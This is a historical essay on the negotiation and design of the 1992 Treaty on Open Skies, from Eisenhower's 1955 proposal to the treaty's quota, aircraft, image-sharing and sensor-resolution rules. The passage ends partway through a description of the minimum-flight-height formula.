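# The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies: how it was negotiated and designed

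## From Eisenhower's proposal to the signing in Helsinki, 1955–1992

The Treaty on Open Skies lets states in North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union observe one another's territory from the air. Within yearly quotas, each member may fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over any part of another member's territory, and all members can obtain the pictures. Twenty-five states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, according to *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, the record kept by the Government of Canada, one of the treaty's two official custodians.

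The treaty is a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that reduces fear of attack by letting states see what their neighbours' forces are doing. It does not limit weapons. John Hawes, who negotiated for the United States, called it "the most extensive confidence-building measure ever negotiated" (Hawes, in *Open Skies*). The talks began between two military alliances, NATO (then the United States, Canada and fourteen European states) and the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union and six Eastern European states). The same governments were also negotiating the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact fell apart during the Open Skies talks, which explains much of what follows.

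### Eisenhower's offer and the Soviet refusal

President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed Open Skies on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The two superpowers would give each other blueprints of their military establishments and then open their countries to each other's photographic aircraft. Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, traces the idea to a panel of experts whom Eisenhower's adviser Nelson Rockefeller had gathered at the Quantico marine base that summer. The panel wanted to test whether the Soviet leaders were serious about disarmament, and their willingness to accept inspection seemed a good measure. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held out until the night before the speech. The plan's "drama and substance" and the absence of any risk to the United States won him over.

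Premier Nikolai Bulganin at first told the summit that the proposal had merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that it was an espionage plot. Two weeks later Bulganin followed Khrushchev in opposing it, telling the Supreme Soviet that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked. He also objected, fairly, that the plan left out American bases in other countries.

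The Soviet Union had more to lose. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) point out in *Open Skies*, a history published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that the United States was already an open society, while outsiders could learn little about the Soviet Union. In 1955, American bombers had the weapons to strike Soviet forces but lacked accurate target data, which survey flights would have supplied. Peter Jones, who later helped draft the Canadian position on the 1989 proposal, gives a different reason in *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (2014): Soviet leaders feared that the flights would show how weak they were. The two explanations are compatible, because secrecy protects a weaker country whose rival does not know how much weaker it is.

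It is less clear whether Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to accept. Dunay and colleagues think it plausible that the White House knew the answer in advance, and Jones calls the refusal a valuable propaganda victory. The United States soon began photographing Soviet territory without permission, using high-altitude U-2 aircraft. *The Treaty on Open Skies*, an official American history (Clear and Block 1999), counts 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union between 1956 and 1960. Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, the same year the first American reconnaissance satellite programme began. From then on the superpowers could watch each other from orbit, but their allies lacked this ability, and that gap eventually led to the revival of Eisenhower's idea.

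Soviet policy on inspection hardly changed until 1986. At a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building, Western delegations wanted the right to check large exercises on the ground and from the air, which Soviet negotiators called legalised spying. Twenty days before the close, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, arrived and accepted both kinds of inspection. Dunay and colleagues tentatively attribute the reversal to Mikhail Gorbachev's victory in the leadership's internal struggles. The Stockholm delegates never decided whose aircraft the inspectors would use. They left the two states concerned to choose one "by mutual agreement" and did not specify what would happen if the states failed to agree. Negotiators argued over whose aircraft to use again four years later.

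### Bush's speech and the NATO paper

On 12 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush, speaking at Texas A&M University, proposed trying Open Skies again, this time including the allies of both superpowers. Gorbachev had been promising *glasnost*, or openness, and Bush said that Soviet acceptance of the flights "would reveal their commitment to change". The proposal also had a political motive. Clear and Block note that Gorbachev's stream of arms control offers had been overshadowing the new administration.

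Accounts differ on who had the idea. John Noble, the Canadian official who later led his country's delegation to the talks, says that his staff developed it after Bush's visit to Ottawa in February 1989, and that Prime Minister Brian Mulroney put it to Bush in early May, warning that Gorbachev might otherwise propose it first (Noble (2020), in *Canada's Role in German Unification*). Dunay and colleagues report that the White House's National Security Council staff was already considering Open Skies in a general review, as a deal between the two superpowers, and that Mulroney's contribution was to argue for including the allies. Noble's recollection that sounding out officials in Washington that April was "like pushing on an open door" is consistent with this. Bush saw a proposal that Gorbachev could hardly refuse in public, but Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, thought it "smacked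 of gimmickry" in an age of satellites. By his own account, Scowcroft lost the argument because he had nothing better to offer.

The case for including the allies was the stronger part of the plan. A treaty between only the two superpowers would have added little to what either knew, because both had spy satellites. Flights would give Canada, Hungary or Norway a source of information that no superpower controlled. Aircraft also have some advantages over satellites, as Canada's foreign minister Joe Clark argued at the time, because they can fly below cloud and do not follow predictable orbits.

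Nobody had told the other NATO governments about the proposal. At their summit later that month, the allies called it "an important initiative" and promised careful study and wide consultations. Noble remembers this as unanimous endorsement, but Dunay and colleagues read the promise of study and consultations as a complaint. American officials had little beyond the President's words to go on, and they now had to face the prospect of Soviet-bloc aircraft photographing the United States. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies concluded that one such flight a week, with enough warning, would be tolerable.

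By December the alliance had an agreed position, which NATO (1989) published as the "Basic Elements" of an Open Skies regime. Noble says the draft was Canadian. Its main points were these:

- All territory would be open, in Asia and North America as well as in Europe, and only flight safety could justify a restriction.
- Each state would accept a number of flights that depended on its size, from one a quarter for the smallest to several a month for the largest.
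- Aircraft could carry any sensor except equipment for intercepting signals.
- A visiting crew would give 16 hours' notice of its arrival and file its flight plan within six hours of landing. The hosts would then have 24 hours to check the route and search the aircraft.
- No state would fly over a member of its own alliance, and the flight totals of the two alliances would roughly match.

The last of these points had caused a dispute inside NATO. The United States saw Open Skies as a transaction between two blocs. France wanted a treaty among individual states, arguing that some members of the Warsaw Pact might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. France was also willing to admit Europe's neutral countries, but the United States was reluctant. The compromise mostly followed the American line. Membership would start with the two alliances, and NATO would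 consider other Europeans "at an appropriate time". The Americans had less difficulty with the Soviet Union, which also liked the bloc format because it supported Soviet standing among the Eastern Europeans.

France turned out to be right within about two months. The Basic Elements paper nonetheless remained NATO's position, because the allies had found it so hard to agree on that they were unwilling to reopen it.

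### Ottawa and Budapest

The preparations went well enough. Canadian diplomats toured the Eastern capitals and found the Hungarians eager to take part, partly to demonstrate their independence from the Soviet Union. Hungary allowed a Canadian military aircraft to make a trial flight over its territory on 4–7 January 1990, according to Diplomacy & Trade, a Hungarian magazine. Soviet officials were the most sceptical and still worried that the flights would do them more harm than good.

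When the foreign ministers of the 23 states met in Ottawa on 12 February, three months after the Berlin Wall fell, they had more than Open Skies to discuss. Outside the formal sessions, the two German states and the four powers that had occupied Germany after 1945 agreed on a format for negotiating German unification, and the American and Soviet ministers reached a deal on troop cuts. Several NATO ministers were furious at being left out. Noble, with good reason, regards the unification talks as the real achievement of the conference.

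Four working groups discussed Open Skies itself until 28 February. One dealt with aircraft, sensors and inspectors, another with quotas and geographical scope, and a third with the conduct of flights. All three ran into major problems. The fourth, on legal and institutional matters, settled a few simple questions: which governments would hold the official documents, how the treaty would enter into force, and which language versions would be authentic. The negotiators did not agree on whose aircraft would fly, what areas a state could close, how many flights it must accept, how sharp the pictures could be, or who would see them.

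When the second round opened in Budapest on 23 April, the foreign ministers were keeping 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony, but the round ended on 10 May without a treaty to sign. Soviet negotiators did accept radar that can form images through cloud, provided its resolution was coarse, and the gap on quotas narrowed a little. The American delegation began to drop the bloc-to-bloc approach, under pressure from its European allies and after American officials had come to know Eastern European leaders such as Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa. The talks then stopped for more than a year.

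The end of the Cold War made the negotiations harder in some ways, because the proposal on the table assumed two sides. Before Ottawa, the Soviet delegation had bargained with its allies for a month and made concessions to reach a joint position. Once there, it presented the joint text but went back to its old views on several disputed points, since there was no longer much of an alliance to hold together. Noble recalled that every Warsaw Pact minister, except perhaps the Bulgarian, kept a distance from the Soviet position. By Budapest, nearly everyone, including the Soviet Union's own allies, clearly wanted to use their flights over the Soviet Union. A quota formula that balanced sixteen states against seven could not reassure a government that now faced 22 potential observers and had no partners. Rather than finish a treaty for a Europe that was disappearing, the delegates in effect waited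 to see what would replace it.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure. In its report recommending ratification of the treaty, the U.S. Department of State (1992) attributed the stalemate to Soviet unwillingness to open all territory. Jones blames both the Soviet military, for obstructing real transparency, and American intelligence agencies, for trying to write in rules that would let the United States use far better sensors than anyone else had. Wallner's German study, *Das Open Skies Regime*, supports Jones on the American part. The United States pressed within NATO for flights with its superior equipment and for no duty to share the sensors or the data outside the alliance, and even the Soviet Union's restive allies objected to that. Jones's account is more convincing than the State Department's, since the department was making a case to the Senate and had little reason to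 dwell on American obstruction.

### What broke the deadlock

Clear and Block attribute the long gap mainly to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the war that followed. But the talks had already lapsed in May, so the Gulf crisis can explain only why the pause lasted so long. The same diplomats were also busy with German unification and the CFE negotiation. The CFE negotiation turned out to matter most, for two reasons.

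The CFE Treaty did not settle aerial inspection, which left a gap for Open Skies to fill. On 14 June 1990 the NATO states proposed adding inspection from the air to the treaty. The United States and Canada estimated that this could replace a quarter or more of the ground inspections, but Germany and Britain doubted it was wise to raise such a complicated subject so late. The Warsaw Pact replied in August with a draft that avoided every hard question, including who would own the aircraft and what they would carry. The negotiators dropped the proposal rather than delay the main treaty, and promised only to work out aerial inspections in later talks.

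The second reason is that the Soviet Union moved some 57,300 heavy weapons east of the Urals, beyond the reach of the CFE Treaty's limits and inspections, before the treaty was signed in Paris in November 1990. These were 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. It also relabelled three army divisions as naval infantry and claimed that this exempted them from the treaty. The other signatories found out from the figures handed over the day before the ceremony.

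It took more than half a year to resolve this. The Soviet government promised not to form the weapons into a strategic reserve or store them ready for a quick return, and agreed to report where they were. Only the few states with satellites could check. Open Skies, which in 1989 had offered countries like Poland or the Netherlands a gesture of goodwill, would cover Siberia and so now offered them a way to look at a particular set of tanks.

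Dunay and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union still had a reason to accept Open Skies, because it was the only arrangement that would put Soviet aircraft over the United States and Canada, which Soviet strategists valued highly.

Other developments in the first half of 1991 improved the prospects for a treaty. Hungary and Romania, uneasy neighbours, signed their own Open Skies agreement in May, which showed that two states could write workable rules for such flights. Bush made the American intelligence agencies give up their attempt at a one-sided advantage, and NATO softened its positions on sensors, aircraft and data sharing. Soon after the partial settlement over the missing weapons, the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote to his Soviet counterpart proposing that the talks resume. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, a defence organisation whose presidency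 Germany was taking over. The Soviet government found the Union easier to deal with than NATO, and Genscher had earned some trust in Moscow during the talks on German unification.

The Soviet military still held out. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. According to Jones, the favourable Soviet answer came only after the coup attempt, once the opponents of Open Skies had lost their posts. Dunay and colleagues say that the coup "changed everything", and the State Department also dates the Soviet decision to open all territory to the weeks that followed. The Soviet delegation's behaviour at an exploratory meeting in Vienna in early September supports this account. The delegation had no new instructions, but it was so sure of getting them that it acted as if they had already come, and it did not object to a target date of March 1992.

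Soviet negotiators agreed to open the whole country before the USSR dissolved, and Russia inherited the decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Treaty Precludes Military Surprises Worldwide*, written in the week of the signing, attributed the concession to negotiators from the "then-intact USSR", and Clear and Block place it at the Vienna session of November 1991. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, use a common shorthand when they credit a newly formed Russian government with agreeing to it by 1992.

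The failed coup explains why the Soviet Union agreed when it did, but the missing tanks and NATO's concessions better explain why there was still a proposal to accept after two failed rounds of talks and the end of the original East–West contest.

### Vienna, and who could sign

Formal negotiations resumed in Vienna on 4 November 1991. By Christmas, the delegates had drafted about a third of the treaty and its annexes. They had not yet agreed on sensors or image sharing, and the Soviet Union, one of the principal parties, dissolved that December.

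At Almaty on 21 December the former Soviet republics agreed that Russia would take over the Soviet seat in international organisations. The agreement did not cover negotiations in progress, but Russia took the Soviet seat at the Open Skies talks anyway and no one objected. Admitting Ukraine and Belarus was harder. The other delegations wanted both in the talks, partly to recognise their sovereignty and partly because their airspace lies between Russia and most of the rest of Europe. But neither had yet joined the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forum of European and North American states that later became the OSCE, and one delegation objected to admitting them before they had. The Canadian chair therefore suspended the formal session and continued the talks informally until the CSCE's ministers met in Prague at the end of January, when the two could join the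 CSCE and then the talks.

The treaty was also open to nine other republics: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. All but Georgia had signed up to the new Commonwealth. Any of the nine could sign the treaty before it entered into force or join at any time afterwards without anyone's consent.

Sweden, Switzerland and other neutral states got less favourable terms than Tajikistan, which had a right to join although it had taken no part in the negotiation. The neutral states had been left out because the talks were between alliances, and they now argued, logically, that with the Warsaw Pact dissolved there was no reason to exclude them. Poland and Hungary were by then as non-aligned as Sweden. But a quarrel between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could take part had made membership a delicate subject, and the neutral states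 remained observers. They could apply to join once the treaty was in force, but any existing member could block them.

Representatives of 24 states initialled the treaty text on 21 March 1992, and foreign ministers signed it three days later in Helsinki, where the CSCE was meeting. The negotiations had taken place outside the CSCE, but CSCE ministers welcomed the treaty in a declaration, according to the OSCE.

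Twenty-five states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, though published counts run from 24 to 27. The White House announced that the United States had signed "along with Canada and 22 European nations", which makes 24 (Fitzwater (1992), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Open Skies Treaty*), and Bell and Wier repeat the figure. That count matches the list of states that had initialled the text but omits Georgia, which took no part in the negotiations but was invited to sign and did so in Helsinki. Dunay and colleagues give 26. The current record of the Government of Canada, which holds the official documents jointly with Hungary, also has 26 entries dated 24 March 1992, but two of them are the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which were still one country that day. Counting Czechoslovakia once, as the Dutch government's *Treaty on Open Skies* record does, gives 25. Clear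 and Block reach 27 by counting the two halves of Czechoslovakia separately and adding Kyrgyzstan, which signed in December 1992.

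## The signed rules on quotas, aircraft, routes and shared images

### Quotas

The treaty dropped NATO's plan to balance the flight totals of two alliances and instead gave each state, or group of states, its own quotas. Its passive quota is the number of observation flights it must accept over its territory each year, and its active quota is the number it may conduct over others. Under Article III, a state's total active quota cannot exceed its total passive quota.

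Annex A, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, lists the passive quotas, the number of flights each state must accept a year. The United States accepted 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine accepted 12 each. Norway accepted seven, and Denmark, Poland, Romania and the Benelux countries (counted as one) accepted six each. Most other states accepted four, and Portugal two. The U.S. Department of State called the numbers "loosely scaled" to size. Spain, for example, accepted no more flights than Hungary, which is about a fifth as large.

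Deciding who would use these flights was harder, because almost every government wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. Annex A therefore includes a first distribution of active quotas, and under its rules no state had to accept more than 75 per cent of its passive quota at the start. For Russia and Belarus, the limit was 31 flights (75 per cent of 42, rounded down). The negotiators assigned 28 of these. The United States got eight, Britain, France and Germany three each, Canada, Italy, Norway and Turkey two each, and Benelux, Denmark and Poland one each. According to Dunay and colleagues, the negotiators held back two of the other three for Sweden and one for Finland, which they expected to join later.

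Adding up the flights assigned over each territory shows how lopsided the demand was:

| Territory | Passive quota | 75 per cent, rounded down | Flights assigned over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Poland | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Romania | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Canada | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 |

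The flights assigned over Ukraine reached its limit, and they stayed within it only because the United States and Canada shared one flight and Italy and Turkey shared another. The five flights over Poland exceed the four that the 75 per cent rule allows, and Annex A does not explain why. Of the 31 flights available over the United States, 27 went unassigned, and Russia and Belarus took the other four.

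The NATO paper of 1989 would have barred allies from flying over one another. The treaty contains no such ban, but the first distribution of quotas included no flights by one NATO member over another. Russia's former allies were interested in flying over Soviet territory, but only Poland got a flight over Russia and Belarus. Hungary and Romania each got one flight over the other.

Article III gives each state the right to as many flights over another state as that state has over it. States did not always use this right. For example, the United States had eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which had four in return. To stop a state from concentrating on one target, another rule limits its flights over any other state to half its own total active quota or half the other state's passive quota, whichever is less. If the rule is read literally, the first distribution broke it, since eight of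 the nine American flights (counting the shared one) were over Russia and Belarus. The figures fit only if the negotiators were counting the most flights a state could ever hold, which for the United States is 42. Dunay and colleagues do list 42 as the American active quota.

Member states review the distribution of flights every year. If they cannot agree within three weeks on a particular state's flights, that state's distribution from the previous year stays in place.

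### Groups of states and flight distances

Small countries wanted to share the cost of aircraft and flights, but the negotiators did not want groups of states to recreate alliances. At Budapest, NATO proposed that up to three states could form a group, but only if none was larger than 100,000 square kilometres, which would have suited Benelux and few others. The treaty instead allows two kinds of group, one devised by the French delegation and the other by the German.

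In the French version, members may redistribute their active quotas among themselves but keep separate passive quotas. A flight that crosses two members counts as two flights for the observer. In return, outsiders may exceed their quota for any one member by 50 per cent if they make fewer flights over the rest of the group. The members of the Western European Union chose this form.

In the German version, the members of a group hold their quotas in common, much like a single state, and a flight over several members counts once. Russia and Belarus chose this form. A state that thinks a group unduly restricts its right to fly can complain to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), the body of all treaty parties in Vienna.

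Quotas limit only the number of flights, so the treaty also needed to limit their length. Annex A sets a maximum distance for flights from each starting airfield. In 1992 this was 5,000 or 6,500 kilometres in Russia and Belarus, between 3,000 and 4,900 in the United States, 1,200 in Germany and 860 in Hungary. The cameras may cover up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft. The longest flight over Russia could therefore photograph at most 650,000 square kilometres, about 4 per cent of the country, while one flight over Hungary could in principle cover 86,000 of its 93,000 square kilometres. Observers need many flights to see much of Russia, which increased the competition for flights there.

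### Whose aircraft, and over what territory

The Soviet military wanted the observed state to supply the aircraft because it feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. Soviet negotiators had already taken this position at Stockholm in the 1980s, when they turned down even a proposal to use aircraft from neutral countries. The United States and most other states would have been content for observers always to use their own aircraft.

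The Soviet draft for the Ottawa conference would also have let a state close areas on grounds of "national security" and temporarily close training areas and space launch sites for safety. Later the Soviet delegation asked that aircraft stay above 10,000 metres over nuclear power plants, chemical plants and densely populated areas. Even the Soviet Union's allies did not support closed areas.

The Soviet delegation also demanded that flights cover members' military bases in other countries, such as the American bases in the Philippines. That would have required the consent of governments not at the talks. Dunay and colleagues suspect that Soviet opponents of Open Skies may have been behind the idea, which the delegation eventually dropped.

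US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze worked out a trade at Irkutsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union would open its entire territory, including airspace normally closed to aircraft. In return, any state could insist on providing the aircraft for flights over its own territory, an arrangement known as the taxi option. Dunay and colleagues call this decisive in winning over the Soviet military.

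Dunay and colleagues date the Irkutsk meeting between Baker and Shevardnadze to early October 1990, but it took place on 1–2 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Baker, Shevardnadze OK Cooperation in Asia; No Afghan Breakthrough* (1990) reported on 2 August that the two had just finished two days of talks there. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on the August 1990 Trip of Secretary of State James Baker* also places the talks in August. Elsewhere in their book, Dunay and colleagues date another compromise between the two ministers, on all-weather sensors, to August.

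The Soviet Union committed itself to opening all its territory only after the failed coup, a year after the agreement at Irkutsk. Hartmann, who led the German delegation in Vienna, recalls in *Inkrafttreten des »Vertrags über den Offenen Himmel«* (2001) that the Soviet military leadership still had reservations. The American side was also slow. According to Clear and Block, it accepted the taxi option in part in November 1991 and fully only in January 1992. Most likely, the ministers found the right terms in 1990, but it took the coup and another round of talks to turn them into commitments.

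Under the signed text, the observing party brings the aircraft unless the observed party chooses to provide one, an arrangement known as the taxi option (Article VI, Section I). The observer may also borrow an aircraft from another member, which matters to states that have none. The United States and others attached a condition to the taxi option to prevent hosts from offering aircraft with poor cameras. Under Article IV, the host's aircraft must carry every permitted type of sensor at the full permitted capability, after an introductory period, unless the two sides agree otherwise. An observer that brings its own aircraft may fit weaker sensors. The host's aircraft must also be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling, and the observer may put its own people on board to watch the sensors operate.

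Under Article VI, Section II, an observer may plan a route to see "any point on the entire territory" of the other state. The treaty reflects the Soviet request for special treatment of nuclear and chemical plants only in a reference to hazardous airspace, a category from international civil aviation. If a route crosses such airspace, the host must name the danger and then either suspend the activity that causes it or propose another height, route or time. No change may put any point out of view. National security is not a ground for refusal, a point the State Department repeated four times in its article-by-article analysis for the Senate, as Dunay and colleagues note.

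Besides flight safety, the only remaining geographical limit is that aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. The limit applies to the flight path, so sideways-pointing cameras can still photograph the ten-kilometre strip along the border.

Before the treaty entered into force, states tested this openness with trial flights over the White House, the space shuttle launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos. Observation flights take priority over regular air traffic, and one over Frankfurt airport stopped all other flights there for about an hour and a half. Dunay and colleagues doubt that anyone will repeat that flight.

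### One flight, hour by hour

Suppose that Canada wants to fly over Russia, and that its crew plans to land at 08:00 on a Thursday at an airfield where observation flights may start. Articles VI and VIII set the following timetable:

- Monday, 08:00. This is the latest time for Canada to give notice, 72 hours before arrival. The notice goes to Russia and every other member. It lists the crew, the aircraft, the place of arrival and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route.
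- Tuesday, 08:00. Russia must reply within 24 hours of the notice. If it is using the taxi option, it names the aircraft it will supply.
- Thursday, 08:00. The Canadians land, and they have 96 hours to complete the flight. Russian officials check that the covers over the sensors are in place, and then inspect the aircraft. Clear and Block say that this can take up to eight hours. It must end at least four hours before take-off.
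- Thursday, 12:00. The Canadians hand over their mission plan, with the route, heights and any stops. Russia has until 16:00 to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides have not agreed by 20:00, the Canadians can call off the flight without losing any of their quota.
- Friday, 12:00. This is the earliest time for take-off, 24 hours after Russia received the plan.
- Monday, 08:00. The flight must be over by now, unless both sides agree to an extension. The Canadians normally leave within 24 hours of finishing it.

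Either side can ask for a sensor test over a ground target. If Russia requests a separate demonstration flight for the test, Canada can have up to 24 more hours to complete its mission.

During the flight, Russian monitors are on board, including one at each sensor control station. The aircraft flies directly between the points in the plan. It may not circle over a place or cross its own track at the same point more than once. The pilot may leave the route because of weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency. If that takes the aircraft more than 50 kilometres off course, Russia can have all the sensors switched off beyond that limit.

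Russia may prohibit a flight that does not comply with the treaty, or one whose crew arrives more than 24 hours late. It must then explain the prohibition in writing to all members within seven days. After a completed flight, both sides sign a mission report that records the route, the weather, and when and where each sensor was used. Canada sends the report to every member within seven days of leaving.

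The timetable gives a host plenty of warning. Russia would know about a Canadian visit four days before the earliest possible take-off, and would know the planned route a full day before. NATO's 1989 paper had proposed only 16 hours' notice of arrival. States can also coordinate their flights each quarter, in which case the host may know of a visit weeks ahead.

Dunay and colleagues conclude that the day between the mission plan and the flight is long enough to hide movable equipment, though some surprise remains. A commander could drive a missile launcher into a shed or call off an exercise. It would be much harder to hide a runway, a barracks or a new factory, or to clear a depot of several thousand tanks. The treaty is therefore better suited to monitoring large forces and fixed installations than to catching small violations.

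### Who gets the pictures

The Soviet Union insisted from the start on "equality in acquiring and in access to information". Its delegates argued at Ottawa that Western countries would otherwise use their better technology to gather intelligence over Eastern Europe. At Budapest the American delegate, John Hawes, objected that sharing the pictures would encourage countries to improve their camouflage. This was a reasonable concern, since a government that sees photographs of its own bases learns what it has failed to hide. But the treaty was meant to inform states without satellites, so it could hardly keep the pictures from most of its members.

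The Soviet position largely prevailed. Article IX gives the observed party the right to a copy of what the sensors recorded. Every other member may request and buy a copy from the observing party, and can use the mission reports to judge which flights might be worth asking about. Iceland can buy photographs from an American flight over Siberia without owning an aircraft or using any of its own quota. Hartmann stresses that buyers can be sure they are getting unaltered raw data. However, members do not have to share their analysis, so a state with skilled photo interpreters still has an advantage.

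Several rules protect the quality and authenticity of the copies. Both sides must be present when the film goes into a sealed container. Whichever state develops the film must let up to two officials from the other watch each step. If a flight produces two original negatives, the state that did not provide the aircraft chooses which one to keep, so the other state has no reason to make one worse.

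The treaty also restricts when aircraft may collect and transmit data. Sensors must stay off while an aircraft crosses other countries on its way to or from a mission (Article VII). Covers or other devices block the sensors, and crews can remove or operate these only from outside the aircraft (Article IV). During an observation flight the crew may view images on board to check that the sensors work, but Article IX forbids sending any data from the aircraft. Dunay and colleagues explain that live pictures could help an attacker choose targets almost in real time.

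Members may use the data only for the purposes of the treaty. In practice this restricts the data to government agencies, although the pictures are not classified. Journalists and independent researchers have no right to copies. Dunay and colleagues already considered this rule somewhat outdated in 2004, when anyone could buy satellite photographs with a resolution of a metre or better.

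## Permitted sensors, resolution limits and aircraft certification

### The sensor bargain

NATO's 1989 paper had allowed almost any sensor. By May 1990, when the Western states presented a draft treaty at Budapest, they had narrowed this to eleven types, which Dunay and colleagues list. Besides cameras, infrared devices and radar, these included air samplers, spectrometers, gravity meters and magnetometers, which collect evidence other than pictures. The Soviet delegation would accept only film cameras and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works through cloud, and it wanted the radar's resolution to be no finer than 10 metres.

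Baker and Shevardnadze narrowed their differences in August 1990 by agreeing that the sensors should work in all weather. This meant including radar, but they had not yet settled its resolution. The negotiators eventually chose three metres, which Dunay and colleagues consider too coarse to detect individual vehicles reliably, so observers can look only for large objects in cloudy weather.

The Western states also persuaded the others to include infrared line scanners, which form images from the heat given off by the ground. They wanted these for winter flights in the north, where daylight is short and faint. They had less success with electro-optical cameras, which record light electronically instead of on film. American satellites had carried such cameras since the 1970s, while most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s, and Russia objected to including the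 whole category because it was so far behind. The two sides settled on the narrower category of "video cameras", which the Western states accepted because it left a way to introduce better electronic cameras later.

Article IV therefore permits four kinds of sensor, all of which make images:

| Sensor | Finest permitted resolution | Conditions | What the images can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 centimetres | Daylight, with no cloud in the way | Military sites and general types of vehicle, such as car, truck or tank |
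| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | As for film | As for film, with a live picture on board |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | Day or night, through light haze but not cloud | Heat from vehicles and factories, and so whether they are in use |
| Radar | 3 metres | Day or night, through cloud | Large objects such as buildings, airports and ships |

Crews rely mainly on the film cameras and usually take overlapping pictures, which analysts can view in stereo to judge the height of an object. An aircraft may carry one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, and three framing cameras, one pointing down and one to each side. The infrared limit applies to neighbouring surfaces that differ in temperature by 3 degrees Celsius. The radar may record a strip up to 25 kilometres wide, on one side of the aircraft at a time. Its three-metre limit corresponds to separating two reflectors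 whose centres are five metres apart, so two tanks parked closer together could merge into one bright spot.

Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members. The treaty does not explain this rule, but it fits the Soviet demand for equal access to information and prevents the one-sided advantage that American intelligence agencies had sought. A government would in any case hesitate to put a secret camera on an aircraft that foreign inspectors were going to examine in detail, both on paper and panel by panel.

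Hosts using the taxi option had until 1 January 2006 to install the full set of sensors. Until then, observers could use infrared scanners only if both sides agreed.

The OSCC set minimum standards for the host's cameras in its Decision 4 (text in *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen*, Tractatenblad, 2002). The panoramic camera had to achieve a ground resolution of 30 centimetres from a height of at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees. Over flat ground, that gives a strip about 17 kilometres wide. Without such a standard, a host could have met the resolution limit with a camera that covered very little ground.

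Even good cameras covered much less than the 50 kilometres on each side the treaty allows. The panoramic camera shared by ten NATO members reached 14.5 kilometres on each side. On the longest flight over Russia permitted in 1992, it could have photographed about 190,000 square kilometres, a little over 1 per cent of the country, compared with the 4 per cent the treaty's limits would allow.

### Making 30 centimetres measurable

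Article II defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that an observer can distinguish as separate. Specialists usually measure this with a target of black bars separated by white spaces of the same width, and count the width of one bar plus one space. Under Decision 3, which the OSCC adopted on 29 June 1992, analysts count only the bar. A camera that can just separate bars 30 centimetres wide is therefore at the treaty's limit, although its resolution by the usual measure is 60 centimetres.

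Dunay and colleagues report that the decision to use the coarser measure of resolution surprised many observers and disappointed participants who had expected sharper pictures. But Annex D of the treaty, signed three months earlier, already equated resolution with the width of the smallest distinguishable bar. This supports Dunay and colleagues' suspicion that the negotiators had intended the coarser measure all along.

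The coarser standard was still good enough for the treaty's main purpose. Dunay and colleagues print a satellite picture of a vehicle depot at Tiraspol in Moldova, in which each pixel covers a metre of ground. Military trucks, some towing artillery, are recognisable in it, even though the treaty allows pictures about three times sharper.

A camera records less detail from higher up, so the negotiators could convert a limit on detail into a minimum flying height. The calculation also depends on contrast, because black bars on a white background are easier to distinguish than a green truck on grass. Annex D requires a test target with a contrast of at least 5 to 1, but it left the OSCC to choose a lower reference contrast, between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, by 30 June 1992. The commission chose 2.3 to 1 a day before the deadline.

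Decision 3 gives the following formula for the minimum flight height (Hmin), the lowest height at which a crew may use a given camera:

**Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hi × (La / Li) × (Ka / Ki)^m ]**

The sum runs over all the passes that the aircraft makes above the target. The symbols mean:

- n: the number of passes, at least five.
- Hi: the height of the aircraft above the ground on pass i, in metres.
- La: the agreed resolution, 30 centimetres.
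- Li: the width of the narrowest bars that analysts can separate in the picture from pass i, in centimetres.
- Ka: the reference contrast, 0.4.
- Ki: the contrast measured in the picture from pass i.
- m: an exponent of 0.45, derived from laboratory tests of several lenses.

The two K values express contrast on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is the ratio of the film exposure from the white parts of the target to that from the black parts, then K = (C − 1) / (C + 1). The reference ratio of 2.3 to 1 gives a K of 1.3 / 3.3, or about 0.4.

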